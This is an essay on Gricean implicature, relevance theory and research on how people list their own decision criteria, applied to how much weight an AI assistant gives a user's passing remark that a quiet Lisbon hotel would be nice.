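# Gricean pragmatics and the weight an AI assistant should give to preferences mentioned in passing

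## The question, an example, and the basic ideas of conversational inference

Pragmatics is the study of how people convey more than their words literally mean. A dinner guest who says "It's cold in here" may well be asking someone to shut the window, and most hosts understand this without noticing that they have inferred anything. The modern theory of such inferences began with the British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988), who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. The theory now also applies to AI assistants, programs that carry out requests made in ordinary language. Users often mention a preference in passing, and an assistant choosing among several options must decide how much weight to give it.

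### A request for a hotel

Suppose a user writes: "Can you find me a hotel in Lisbon for the conference, 12 to 15 May? I'm a light sleeper, so somewhere quiet would be nice." The assistant finds three hotels with available rooms. It scores each from 0 to 10 on three criteria the user would judge them by: quiet, nearness to the conference, and price (a higher score means better value). Hotel A is silent, remote and poor value. Hotel B is fairly good on every criterion. Hotel C is close and cheap but noisy.

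To rank the hotels, the assistant needs to give each criterion a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it counts, with the weights summing to 1. A hotel's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the matching weight. The remark about quiet could bear on the weights in three ways.

Default weights are the ones the assistant would assume for a typical user who had not mentioned quiet. For a conference traveller, the default weights for quiet, nearness and price might be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. On the exhaustive reading, only quiet matters to this user, so the weights are 1, 0 and 0. On the salient reading, quiet counts for more than it would by default but the other criteria still count, so the weights might be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. On the incidental reading, the remark changes the default weights little or not at all.

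| Hotel | Quiet | Nearness | Price | Exhaustive total (1, 0, 0) | Salient total (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | Incidental total (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 6.25 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 5.75 | 7.4 |

Hotel A is the best choice under the exhaustive reading, B under the salient reading and C under the incidental reading. The facts about the hotels are the same in all three columns of totals, so the answer changes only because the reading does.

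The recommendation depends on the exact weight as well as the label. If quiet has weight *w* and nearness and price share the rest equally, hotel A totals 2.5 + 7.5*w*, hotel C totals 8.5 − 5.5*w*, and hotel B totals 7 whatever *w* is. C scores highest when *w* is below about 0.27, A when *w* is above 0.6, and B in between. Raising the weight on quiet from 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore change an assistant's recommendation from C to B.

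These weights are illustrative and don't come from a survey of travellers. The scores are set so that a different hotel wins under each reading; in many real searches, one hotel would win under all three, and the choice of reading would not matter. Adding up weighted scores is also a simplification. It lets a low price make up for any amount of noise, which may be wrong for someone who cannot sleep at all above a bar. Still, the example shows that the interpretation of a few words said in passing can change which hotel the assistant recommends.

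### Cooperation and the maxims

A hearer can get from such a remark to a conclusion about the speaker's mind because, according to Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, people who talk to each other expect cooperation. Conversations usually have some purpose that both parties recognise, however loosely. Grice's cooperative principle tells each speaker to contribute what that purpose requires at that stage of the exchange. Under it Grice placed four groups of more specific rules, the maxims:

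- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief and being orderly.

Grice phrased the maxims as instructions to speakers, but they matter here mainly as expectations that hearers rely on. He saw them as a special case of how sensible people behave when they do anything together. For example, someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

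Grice had doubts about the second half of Quantity, because saying too much might merely waste time and the maxim of Relation might already rule it out. But he also noticed that surplus information can mislead hearers, who may suppose there is some particular point in providing it. Hearers may treat the light-sleeper remark this way, since the request would have been complete without it.

Grice stated his maxims as if the purpose of talk were the efficient exchange of information, but he called this too narrow and wanted them widened to cover "influencing or directing the actions of others". A user who asks an assistant for a hotel is directing its actions, so the maxims require the user to provide the information it needs to choose well, rather than a full report of their tastes.

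### Implicature and cancellation

In Grice's best-known example, A is standing beside a car that plainly will not move and tells B, "I am out of petrol." B replies, "There is a garage round the corner." B does not say that the garage is open or sells petrol. Yet the reply would be irrelevant if B thought the garage was shut, and A has no reason to think B is being unhelpful. B can also expect A to follow this reasoning, and does nothing to block it. So A concludes that, as far as B knows, the garage is or may be open and has petrol to sell.

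Grice called what B conveys here an implicature. A speaker conveys an implicature without saying it, and the hearer infers it by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. It must be possible to spell out the inference as an argument, even if hearers normally reach the conclusion without working through the steps.

The opening words of the hotel request show how routine this is. "Can you find me a hotel" literally asks about an ability, and "yes" would answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives a similar example, in which people who hear "Could you close the door?" generally close the door. Strictly, Grice's term covers only what someone conveys by stating that something is so. Questions and commands convey unspoken things similarly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* points out, but they fall outside the definition. The distinction matters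 little here, because the part of the message that mentions quiet is a statement.

Conversational implicatures can be cancelled. B could have added "but it may be closed by now" without contradicting anything, and A would have dropped the inference. Grice distinguished explicit cancellation, in which the speaker adds a clause like this one, from contextual cancellation, in which the situation shows that the usual inference does not apply. A speaker cannot cancel what a sentence entails without contradiction, as in "there is a garage round the corner, but there is no garage there".

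This gives a quick test for the hotel request. The user could coherently have written "Somewhere quiet would be nice, though being close to the venue matters more" or "Somewhere quiet would be nice, and honestly nothing else matters." So the sentence's meaning doesn't include any particular weight for quiet. An argument for any of the three readings has to draw on the context and on the user's choice to say this much and no more.

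By contrast, the meaning of "so" commits the user to a link between the clauses it joins. Grice observed that a speaker who says "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" is committed, by the meaning of "therefore", to the man's bravery following from his nationality. He called such implicatures conventional. "So" works in much the same way in "I'm a light sleeper, so somewhere quiet would be nice", where the user presents light sleep as the reason for wanting quiet. An assistant can use that reason when choosing a hotel. One on a street that is loud by day but quiet at night may suit this user very well, while one with a peaceful courtyard and a nightclub next door will not.

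An implicature can also be vague. Grice held that when several suppositions would each make sense of what a speaker said, the speaker conveys only that one or another of them is true, and if the list is open-ended, the implicature is indefinite too. The user may well have meant that quiet deserves some extra attention. But it is hard to believe the user meant 0.5 rather than 0.4, so applying the maxims to the sentence, however carefully, can't produce that number, and it has to come partly from elsewhere.

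### The question under discussion and the prior

An utterance has to be relevant to something, and Grice admitted that he found this part of the theory exceedingly difficult. Linguists now commonly say that it is relevant to the question under discussion, which is the question, spoken or not, that the utterance is understood to answer. *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts 2012, first circulated in 1996) describes a conversation as a kind of game organised around such questions, in which a statement is relevant if it at least partially answers the current one. Large questions break down into smaller ones, so "What do you like?" contains "What food do you like?", and speakers often work towards answering a large question by answering the smaller ones in turn.

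The same words can convey different things in answer to different questions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barb says "I have to work." If Alan has just asked whether she is going to Paul's party, she means that she is not going. If he has asked what she is doing today, she probably means only that she is going to work. The meaning of the user's remark about quiet also depends on the question. If the assistant had first asked "What matters to you in a hotel?", then "somewhere quiet" would look like the user's whole answer, and the silence about price would suggest that price matters less. If it had asked "Would you mind a room facing the street?", the same phrase would answer only that question, and the assistant could not infer anything from it about price or nearness.

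The actual request contains no question. Roberts allows for this, since the questions that organise a conversation are often implicit and hearers reconstruct them from other clues. One clue is what Roberts calls domain goals, the things people want to achieve in the world apart from talking. This user wants to attend a conference and sleep somewhere suitable while there. That makes "Which hotel should I stay in?" a likely overall question, and "How quiet must it be?" one of several smaller questions under it. Roberts deals mainly with questions and assertions, but notes that a hearer who accepts a command takes on the corresponding domain goal. An assistant that accepts the request is therefore committed to finding a hotel that is suitable overall, not just quiet.

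An assistant also brings a prior to the words, which is the probability it gives to a hypothesis about the user before taking the words into account. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 in 100 conference travellers care only about quiet and both would mention it, while one in ten of the other 98 would mention it in passing. Among those who mention quiet, about 2 in 12, or 17 per cent, care about nothing else. The remark makes this exhaustive reading more than eight times as probable, but the reading is still probably wrong.

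Default weights describe how a typical user trades one criterion against another, whereas a prior describes how likely the person typing is to be a particular kind of user. Both should change with what the assistant knows. If a company is paying the bill, price probably matters less to the user, and a user who has complained about noise on three earlier trips is no longer typical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry endorses the philosopher Kim Sterelny's observation that knowing the particular speaker ultimately matters more than knowing exception-prone generalisations about speakers. An assistant meeting a user for the first time has to rely mostly on such generalisations.

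### Meaning, intention and want

People discussing how an assistant should understand its users can easily confuse three questions: what the user's words mean, what the user meant by them, and what the user wants.

Anyone who knows English and a few facts about the occasion, such as which conference the user is referring to, can tell that the words mean the user sleeps lightly and a quiet place would be pleasant. What the user meant depends on their intentions in writing the message, and may include much that the words leave out, such as that quiet should carry some weight in the choice. What the user wants depends on which hotel would in fact suit them, and may include things they never intended to convey and have perhaps never thought about.

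Implicature theory answers the second question. In Grice's account, a speaker implicates something only if the speaker intends the hearer to think it, or is at least willing to let the hearer think it. This leaves out much that matters to the user, such as price. Nothing in the hotel request concerns price ("for the conference" may at least hint at nearness), so it would be a stretch to claim that the user meant anything about it. Yet most users would be annoyed if the assistant ignored it. An assistant needs the answer to the third question because it has to pick the hotel where the user will stay.

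Companies that build assistants recognise the gap. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", and to the final goals behind them. It adds what it calls background desiderata, which are standards a response should meet even though the user has not stated them and might not list them if asked. A programmer who wants a bug fixed presumably also wants the code to stay in the same language. In the hotel request, a reasonable price is one such standard.

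The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), drew finer distinctions among the things an AI system might serve: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences that the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, and the person's interests. Gabriel argued that inferring intentions from instructions is already hard, since it may require understanding the culture and practices that give words their implied meaning. Serving those intentions may not be enough either, because people can form them on bad information. Our user might sincerely mean "quiet above all" without knowing that the only silent hotel is an hour from the venue. An assistant that followed that intention would choose hotel A, and the user might well regret it.

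People also don't always have a settled preference to discover. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists several reasons preferences can be a flawed guide for AI systems. The first is that they may be underspecified, and later ones are that they may be misinformed, harmful or adaptive. A traveller who has not seen any prices may have no settled view on how many euros a quieter street is worth, and may form one only when comparing A, B and C.

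None of this means an assistant may overrule a user's words whenever it has a theory about the person. Anthropic also warns against piling up assumptions about what a user "really" wants, and Gabriel concedes that moving from actual to informed preferences means applying a corrective filter to what people do and say. Someone has to choose that filter. What the user meant is still strong evidence of what they want, often the best an assistant has, and inferring weights without it is mostly guesswork. But the assistant has to combine that evidence with the prior and the available options before it knows whether to book A, B or C.

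## When silence means that nothing else matters

The user who wanted a quiet hotel in Lisbon wrote nothing about price. On the exhaustive reading, this omission means that quiet is the user's only criterion, so the assistant should book hotel A even though it is remote and poor value. People do draw inferences like this, often correctly. For example, someone given a shopping list that reads "milk, bread" infers that they shouldn't buy cheese, even though the list doesn't explicitly rule it out.

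### The argument from silence

The reasoning applies Grice's maxim of Quantity. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone says "Some athletes smoke" and hearers conclude that not all athletes do. A cooperative speaker who believed that all athletes smoke would have said so, because that would have been more informative. The hearer therefore concludes that the speaker believes the stronger claim is false.

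Applied to the hotel request, the argument runs as follows:

1. The user could have said that price matters.
2. Saying so would have cost almost nothing.
3. Price was relevant to the question under discussion.
4. The user knows what their own criteria are.
5. The user meant to give the full list of them.
6. So price does not matter to the user.

The opening premises look sound. The user could have mentioned price, adding "and not too expensive" would have taken only four words, and price clearly matters when choosing a hotel.

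However, naming a criterion takes little effort only if the user has to name just one. A traveller also wants clean sheets, hot water, a door that locks and a reception desk that is open when the flight gets in, and a request that listed all of these would be tiresome to write. Silence about price therefore doesn't show that price is unimportant, any more than silence about clean sheets shows that the traveller would accept dirty ones.

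Critics of Grice have raised the same difficulty about the standard example, "some", and call it overgeneration. "Several athletes smoke" and "13% of all athletes smoke" are both more informative than "Some athletes smoke", yet people who say "some" hardly ever mean to deny either. The derivation has the same form for these sentences as for "All athletes smoke", but it gives the right result only for "all". Hearers must therefore have some way of picking out which unsaid things count as alternatives. For "some", linguists usually assume a ready-made scale of words. No such scale links "quiet" to "cheap", so in the hotel request the alternatives have to come from the conversation.

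The remaining premises are that the user knows their own criteria and that they meant to list them all. Whether the second is true depends heavily on how the remark came about.

### Answering a question and volunteering a remark

Silence about price would mean more if the assistant had asked "What are your requirements?" and the user had answered "Quiet."

Linguists have studied this kind of inference mainly in answers to questions. If someone asks "Who called yesterday?" and hears "Peter", they normally understand that Peter called and nobody else did. *Exhaustive interpretation of complex sentences* (van Rooij and Schulz, 2004) starts from a rule that Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof proposed in 1984. The hearer considers all the situations in which the answer is true and keeps those in which the question's predicate, here "called yesterday", applies to as few things as possible. "Peter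 called" is true whether Peter alone called or Mary did too, but the set of callers is smaller in the first case, so the hearer concludes that only Peter called.

The same rule applies to "What are your requirements?" The predicate is now "is a requirement of yours". The answer "Quiet" is true if the user's requirements are quiet alone, quiet and price, quiet and nearness, or all three. The smallest of these sets contains only quiet, which gives the exhaustive reading that quiet is the user's only requirement.

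The assistant cannot use the rule to infer how many criteria the user has when the user volunteers the remark. The overall question is then something like "Which hotel should I stay in?", and its predicate applies to hotels, so the rule limits the set of suitable hotels rather than the set of criteria. Van Rooij and Schulz restricted their discussion to answers to explicit questions, partly because context so strongly influences which implicatures arise.

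A footnote in Sauerland (2004), *Scalar Implicatures in Complex Sentences*, contrasts two uses of "It's raining." Normally, the sentence conveys nothing about whether John sneezed. But as an answer to "Can you tell me whether it is raining and whether John sneezed?", it does seem to convey that he didn't, because the question made sneezing an alternative. Similarly, a question about requirements makes price an alternative, along with everything else a guest might require. It also gives the user a chance to list all their requirements and a reason to do so, since the assistant is about to act on the answer. A user who adds a remark to a finished request has mentioned one thing that might help, but hasn't undertaken to mention everything else that might.

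Some questions don't require a complete list. If the assistant had asked "Is there anything I should know?", then "I'm a light sleeper" would be a good answer even from someone with five other needs. Linguists call this a mention-some answer, and van Rooij and Schulz note that the basic rule cannot account for it. Negative answers can also leave the list open. When the question was "Who called yesterday?", many of the English speakers they consulted took "Not Peter" to mean that Peter did not call and that, for all the speaker knew, others might have. A user who answers "Nothing on a main road" has probably not finished describing the hotel they want.

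Even the one-word answer "Quiet" doesn't quite justify a weight of 1 for quiet and 0 for price and nearness. The assistant asked about requirements, and a person with only one requirement can still prefer to pay less. Hotel B, which scores 7 for quiet, might well meet the requirement, and price and nearness would then be good reasons to choose it over A. The assistant would have needed to ask what matters to the person, not just what they require, to conclude that nothing else does.

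### "No" and "obviously yes"

Another problem with treating silence as denial is that people also leave things out because they are too obvious to mention. The linguist Laurence Horn accounted for this in his revision of Grice, which replaced the maxims of Quantity, Relation and Manner with two principles that limit each other. If speakers follow the Q-principle, they say as much as they can, so hearers can take what was left unsaid to be false. If speakers follow the R-principle, they say no more than they must, so hearers can fill in whatever the speaker could rely on them to supply.

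Hearers can draw opposite conclusions from the same omission. "He entered a house" and "He broke a finger" have the same form, and neither specifies whose house or finger it was. People nevertheless understand that the house was not his own and that the finger was.

When a user doesn't mention price, an assistant could use the Q-principle to infer that price doesn't matter, because the user would have mentioned it if it did. It could also use the R-principle to infer that the user cares about price but had no need to say so, because price nearly always matters.

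Horn's critics, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, say that his principles do not predict which inference to expect. They ask why the Q-principle would yield "not his own house" without also yielding "not his own finger". Other theorists rank the principles but disagree about the order. Stephen Levinson puts the Q-principle first, while Yan Huang generally puts the R-principle first. According to the philosopher Wayne Davis, Levinson's order makes the inference about the finger hard to explain, and Huang's does the same for the one about the house.

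Knowledge of the world seems to settle much of what the principles leave open. People who break a finger usually break their own, and we would normally say that someone who walked into his own house went home. (Cremers, Wilcox and Spector have tested experimentally how prior beliefs affect exhaustive readings.) Most travellers care about price, and one who didn't could usefully tell the assistant so in a few words, such as "money is no object" or "the company is paying".

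The Q-principle also counts against the exhaustive reading. A user who cares only about quiet is unusual, and saying so would be easy, relevant and more informative than just mentioning quiet. If users should say "price matters" when it does, they should also say "price doesn't matter" when it doesn't. Our user said neither, so by the argument from silence both statements would be false.

Sauerland faced a general version of this problem. One form of his theory predicted that anyone who asserts a sentence implicates both that any unrelated sentence is true and that it is false. He considered letting these contradictory implicatures cancel each other out, but thought it implausible that a mind would work so inefficiently, and blocked them by other means. For the hotel request, though, cancelling out seems about right, and silence about price leaves price at roughly its default weight.

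The same goes for criteria few people have. Most conference travellers give no weight to a hotel gym, and those who need one will usually say so. If the user doesn't mention a gym, its weight should stay near zero. Whether the default weight is high or low, silence most naturally implies that the user is fairly ordinary in that respect.

### From "did not say" to "believes it is false"

Suppose the assistant did ask for the user's requirements and the user answered "Quiet." Getting from "the user did not say that price matters" to "price does not matter to the user" still takes an inference. Linguists call it the epistemic step, because it depends on what the speaker knows.

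Sauerland's notation makes the gap easy to see. Let ψ be a more informative statement that the speaker could have made but didn't, and let Kψ mean that it is certain, as far as the speaker knows, that ψ is true. The step then has three parts:

- The speaker did not say ψ. A cooperative speaker who was certain of it would have said it, so ¬Kψ: the speaker is not certain that ψ is true.
- The speaker has a settled view on the matter, so Kψ ∨ K¬ψ: they are certain either that ψ is true or that it is false.
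- Therefore K¬ψ: the speaker is certain that ψ is false.

Grice's maxims support only the conclusion that the speaker is not certain of ψ, which Sauerland calls a primary implicature. He calls the stronger conclusion, that the speaker is certain ψ is false, a secondary implicature. It also requires assuming that the speaker knows whether ψ is true, a point he takes from Horn and the philosopher Scott Soames.

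One of Grice's examples supports only the weaker conclusion. A is planning a holiday in France and asks where a friend lives, and B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." A concludes that B doesn't know which town. It would be absurd to conclude that the friend lives in no particular town.

Van Rooij and Schulz define precisely what it means to assume that a speaker is knowledgeable. They call a speaker competent about a predicate if the predicate applies to the same things in every situation the speaker considers possible. A speaker who is competent about "called yesterday" knows, for each person, whether they called. In their model, the hearer first assumes that the speaker has told everything relevant that they know, and then assumes that the speaker is as competent as the first assumption allows.

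The order matters, as the answer "Peter or Mary called" shows. A fully competent speaker would know which of them called, so this answer would withhold information. The hearer therefore concludes that the speaker doesn't know which of them called. But the speaker may still know that they didn't both call, and hearers often assume the speaker does. In general, hearers credit speakers with as much knowledge as their words and the context allow. They also seem to do this quickly. *Taking the Epistemic Step*, a study of eye movements, reports that hearers are sensitive to the speaker's relevant mental states while still processing what was said.

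A hearer can usually ask whether the speaker was in a position to know, for example whether B was ever told the friend's address. The question may seem unnecessary when the subject is the speaker's own preferences, since users presumably know better than anyone whether price matters to them. Researchers in decision analysis, the study of how people can make difficult choices well, have tested whether people can list what matters to them.

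### Can people list their own criteria?

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) ran three studies with business students who were facing an important decision or had recently faced one. The students first wrote down every objective that was relevant to them. They then saw a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked the ones that applied, and marked which of these matched one they had already written. Any ticked objective without a match was one they recognised as relevant but had failed to name.

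| Study | Decision | Participants analysed | Relevant objectives they had named | Relevant objectives they had missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choosing an MBA programme (full-time students) | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 56% |
| 2 | Choosing an MBA programme (executive students) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 54% |
| 3 | Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 53% |

According to the paper's abstract, participants omitted "nearly half" of their objectives, but the average was slightly over half in all three studies. Participants in the internship study, who were choosing an internship at the time, did no better even with a week to think, a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people.

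Many of the objectives that participants missed were important to them. In the first study, 10 per cent of participants had failed to name the objective they later ranked as most important, and 71 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. In the second, the figures were 35 and 79 per cent. Participants in that study ranked the objectives about a week later, so that they would be less likely to remember which were their own. In the internship study, participants rated importance on a scale from 1 to 9, giving the objectives they had missed an average of 6.8 and the ones they had named 7.4.

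To check that participants were paying attention to the ratings, the researchers included an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees. It scored only 2.9, which suggests that participants weren't just ticking extra boxes to look thorough. The matching also probably made their own lists look more complete than they were. One participant counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as a match for the chance to meet senior managers. The master list may have created some preferences as well as revealing them, since a student might read "availability of electives" and decide on the spot that electives matter. This is harder to rule out, but it does little to support the exhaustive reading, because a traveller who starts to care about price on seeing the bill will be as unhappy with hotel A as one who cared all along.

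Bond and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the classroom. In the 1990s Keeney interviewed 12 executives at Seagate Software, a newly assembled company, about what it should aim to achieve. Each had about an hour, prompts about customers, shareholders and other groups, and a chance to revise their list. Together they produced 39 specific objectives. Each executive named 14 on average, or 36 per cent, and only one named more than half. The comparison is looser than in the studies, because the executives endorsed the combined list as a group instead of each ticking the objectives they had missed.

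These were important decisions with many objectives, and choosing a hotel for three nights is simpler. Price is also easier to think of than "availability of electives". So we can't use the studies to estimate how often travellers forget to mention price, but the findings do undermine the general assumption that people who list their criteria have listed them all.

As a rough illustration, suppose that price matters to 900 out of 1,000 travellers, an invented figure. The assistant asks all of them for their criteria, and those who care about price leave it out 54 per cent of the time, about the rate at which the students missed objectives. Then 486 people who care about price don't mention it, and neither do the 100 who don't care, so 83 per cent of those silent about price still care about it. If nobody asked, and 90 per cent of those who care would have said nothing, the figure is 89 per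 cent, and the assistant has learned almost nothing from the silence. But if only 10 per cent of those who care would leave price out when asked, the figure falls to 47 per cent. Silence in answer to a direct question can therefore be good evidence about a criterion that people rarely forget.

### Why people leave criteria out, and what helps

In a later paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney looked for the causes. They began with a small decision, asking students to write down their objectives for buying a poster for their room and then tick others on a list of 36. They then asked the students why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, about 49 per cent described thinking too narrowly and 36 per cent thinking too little. One wrote that they "didn't think about the obvious things". Only 5 per cent thought listing objectives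 was unnecessary.

The researchers also sorted each master list from the 2008 data into four categories of similar objectives. If people recalled objectives at random, they would name about the same proportion of the relevant ones in every category. But participants in the first study named 2.60 objectives in their best category, where random recall predicted 1.84, and 0.58 in their worst, where it predicted 1.36. People tend to think of several related objectives and miss whole areas. A user thinking about sleep may well mention curtains and mattresses before price.

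Three experiments then tested possible remedies. In the first, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. When the researchers gave them categories such as "personal objectives after graduating" and asked for more, they added another 4.5 on average. The added objectives were nearly as important to them as the originals. But the students might have added them simply because they had a second try.

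To separate the two explanations, in the next experiment students got any help at the outset. Some of the 158 MBA students received categories, some received four sample objectives and some received nothing. Students with categories wrote longer lists than students without help (12.7 objectives against 9.2) but missed just as many relevant objectives, 7.9 on average. Seeing the sample objectives raised the average number missed to 10.8. Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing some items from a list makes the others harder to recall.

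The last experiment, with 295 MBA students, compared ways of asking people for more objectives. Everyone listed their objectives for an internship, an average of 6.39 each. One group then reviewed their lists for anything they had missed. The others first read that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives, and that the ones they leave out are just as important.

| Second request | Average number of objectives added | Participants who added at least one |
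|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| People miss half; add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| People miss half; add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| People miss half; add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| People miss half; add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| People miss half; add any more, using four categories | 3.56 | 81% |

Across the groups, participants rated the added objectives about as highly as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28), so the stronger requests weren't just producing filler. The bare request to review resembles the "Anything else?" that assistants ask at the end of an exchange. Four in five students who got only that request added nothing, while most of those who had read the warning found more to add. A user who answers "No, that's all" has probably told the assistant only that nothing else comes to mind.

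### What else silence can express

A user who knows their criteria may still have several reasons for not naming them. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) arrange these reasons on what they call a ladder of specification in *Position*, a paper on whether natural language could replace programming languages. The ladder runs from saying more than necessary, through full specification, to leaving things open because any result would do.

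The paper places pragmatic underspecification, in which speakers expect the listener to work out what they left unsaid, between full specification and indifference. It covers three situations. Speakers may have a clear intention and rely on shared knowledge to convey it. They may delegate, as when a manager tells an engineer to "handle the deployment". Or they may have latent preferences, which they discover only when they see a result.

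Any of these could lie behind the hotel request. A user with a clear intention has a budget of about 150 euros a night and assumes that anyone booking a conference hotel would aim for about that much. A user who delegates has no figure in mind and trusts the assistant to be sensible. A user with a latent preference hasn't thought about price but will care once they see what hotel A costs, much as shoppers often form preferences while talking to a salesperson. An indifferent user would be equally happy to pay 90 euros or 400, perhaps because someone else is paying.

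Only indifference justifies giving price a weight of zero. Delegation comes closest to indifference, since the user leaves the choice open in both cases. But a person who delegates adopts the listener's judgement and, as Wagner and colleagues point out, does not accept every choice. That person would have grounds for complaint if the listener used no judgement. For the hotel, using judgement means applying something close to the default weights.

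The exhaustive reading requires the user to be indifferent not just to price but also to nearness, cleanliness and everything else except quiet. Wagner and colleagues represent a request as two sets of constraints: explicit ones, which the user states, and implicit ones, which the user expects the result to meet without having stated them. An acceptable result satisfies both sets. On the exhaustive reading, the implicit set is empty, which is hard to believe of almost any request in ordinary language. Because each constraint is either met or not, the model can represent a user who will not pay more than 200 euros, but not one who would pay a little more for a little less noise, so it can't determine how much weight each preference should get.

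### Where the exhaustive reading is right

In formal languages the implicit set can be nearly empty. The command x = 1 + 2 specifies which value to store. As Wagner and colleagues note, it doesn't specify where in memory to put that value, and the programmer will rarely care. No one expects the computer to print the result just because most people would like to see it. Programmers know that the machine will do only what they wrote, so they take care to be complete. Wagner and colleagues also prove that, unless the formal language is very wordy, describing a task in ordinary language takes longer than specifying it formally beyond a certain level of precision.

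An unticked box on a checklist is informative for a different reason. Suppose a booking form has boxes for quiet, price and distance, and the user ticks only quiet. Price was on the form, so the user can't have failed to think of it, and they were invited to tick it even if it seemed obvious. That removes the two most likely explanations for the silence other than indifference, though people also skip boxes out of impatience. The master lists in the studies by Bond and colleagues were checklists of this kind, so leaving an objective unticked there is much better evidence of a student's indifference than failing to write it down.

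The conventions of a type of document can also make silence informative. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job, and says only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. Readers conclude that the student is no good at philosophy. Every premise of the argument from silence holds: the teacher could easily have praised the student's philosophical ability, it was the most relevant thing to mention, the teacher was in a position to judge it, and everyone expects a reference to include the candidate's main strengths.

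Users can also say outright that nothing else matters. "All I care about is quiet" makes the exhaustive reading part of what the words mean, so the assistant doesn't have to infer it. Van Rooij and Schulz draw the same contrast, noting that a speaker can cancel the "not all" in "Paula ate some of the cookies" but not in "Paula ate only some of the cookies". In ordinary speech, though, "all" covers only the things that are still open, so a user who has asked for a hotel in Lisbon from 12 to 15 May still wants that city and those dates.

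An assistant can also be fairly confident that a user's silence means nothing else matters once the user has seen the options. Suppose it shows the user hotels A, B and C, with prices and distances, and the user replies, "Quiet is what matters to me." If A is the quietest, the assistant should book it, because the user has seen its price and distance and had every reason to object if either was a problem.

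## Why mention it at all: the case for giving a mentioned criterion extra weight

An assistant can learn more from our conference traveller's mention of quiet than from their silence about price, which reveals little. The request was complete once it gave the city and the dates, but the user wrote ten more words. People rarely add details for no reason, so the remark is evidence that quiet matters more to this user than the assistant would otherwise have assumed. This is the argument for the salient reading, which favours hotel B.

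### Relevance theory

Grice told speakers to be relevant but left relevance largely unexplained. In *Relevance* (1996, first published in 1986), the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson build a new theory around it. They argue that a single principle of relevance explains how hearers combine the meaning of a sentence with its context.

Sperber and Wilson define relevance as a matter of degree. Information is more relevant to someone the more it improves their picture of the world, by adding a belief, making an existing one more or less certain, or removing a false one. They call these changes cognitive effects. Information is less relevant the more mental effort it takes to process. To a traveller about to book hotel C, "There's a nightclub downstairs" is highly relevant. "There was a nightclub downstairs in 1974" takes about as much effort to understand but has no bearing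 on the booking.

Anyone who speaks is asking for the hearer's attention, which gives the hearer reason to expect something worth attending to. Wilson and Sperber (1994), in *Outline of relevance theory*, argue that every utterance creates this expectation, and that hearers prefer the interpretation that best satisfies it. They call the expectation the presumption of optimal relevance, and it has two parts:

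- The utterance is relevant enough to be worth the hearer's effort.
- It is the most relevant utterance that the speaker was able and willing to produce.

The words "able and willing" make allowance for people who can't think of a better wording, or who hold something back out of politeness.

Hearers then try out interpretations in the order they come to mind, easiest first, and stop at the first one that is as relevant as they expected. Stopping there, without comparing every possible meaning, is reasonable because a speaker who wants to be understood will choose words that bring the intended meaning to mind quickly.

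### How an assistant might interpret "I'm a light sleeper"

The interpretation of the hotel remark that takes the least effort is that the user, like nearly everyone, would prefer a quiet hotel to a noisy one. But the assistant already assumed that, which is why quiet has a default weight of 0.2. If the user meant only this, the assistant has learned nothing from the remark, so it should look for another interpretation.

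The next interpretation is easy to reach because the user has supplied most of what it needs. Light sleepers wake at noises that other people sleep through, some hotels are noisier than others, and a bad night would spoil a day at the conference. Quiet should therefore count for more in choosing this user's hotel than in choosing a typical traveller's. This can change the recommendation from hotel C to hotel B, which makes the remark well worth reading, so the assistant can stop at this interpretation.

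The assistant never reaches the exhaustive reading because it would have to give up its ordinary assumptions about price and nearness, which takes more effort.

The argument has gaps, though. The remark could be worth reading even if it didn't change the weights, since the assistant could book hotel C and use the remark to ask for a room at the back. Critics of relevance theory also object that nobody can measure relevance in Sperber and Wilson's sense, so "relevant enough" has no exact meaning. An assistant that raised the weight on quiet to 0.3 and one that raised it to 0.5 could both claim to have found an interpretation worth the effort.

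In our example, both would lead the assistant to recommend hotel B, so it doesn't need a precise figure. But that is only because of the particular hotels on offer, which the user hadn't seen when writing.

### What a mention is evidence of

What people mention may matter to them, but it isn't necessarily what matters most. The most important thing about any hotel is that it has a free room on the right nights. A silent, cheap hotel next door to the venue is no use if it is full. Yet hardly anyone writes "and it should have a room available", because any assistant would check without being told. Travellers do sometimes ask for a kettle, though most of them would give it up for a slightly better location.

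A better answer is that people mention a criterion when they think the hearer would otherwise give it the wrong weight. The user has no need to correct the assistant about the free room, because they already agree on it, but the assistant would have given the kettle no weight. The disagreement also has to matter enough to be worth mentioning, so a user with a slight preference for odd-numbered floors probably won't bring it up.

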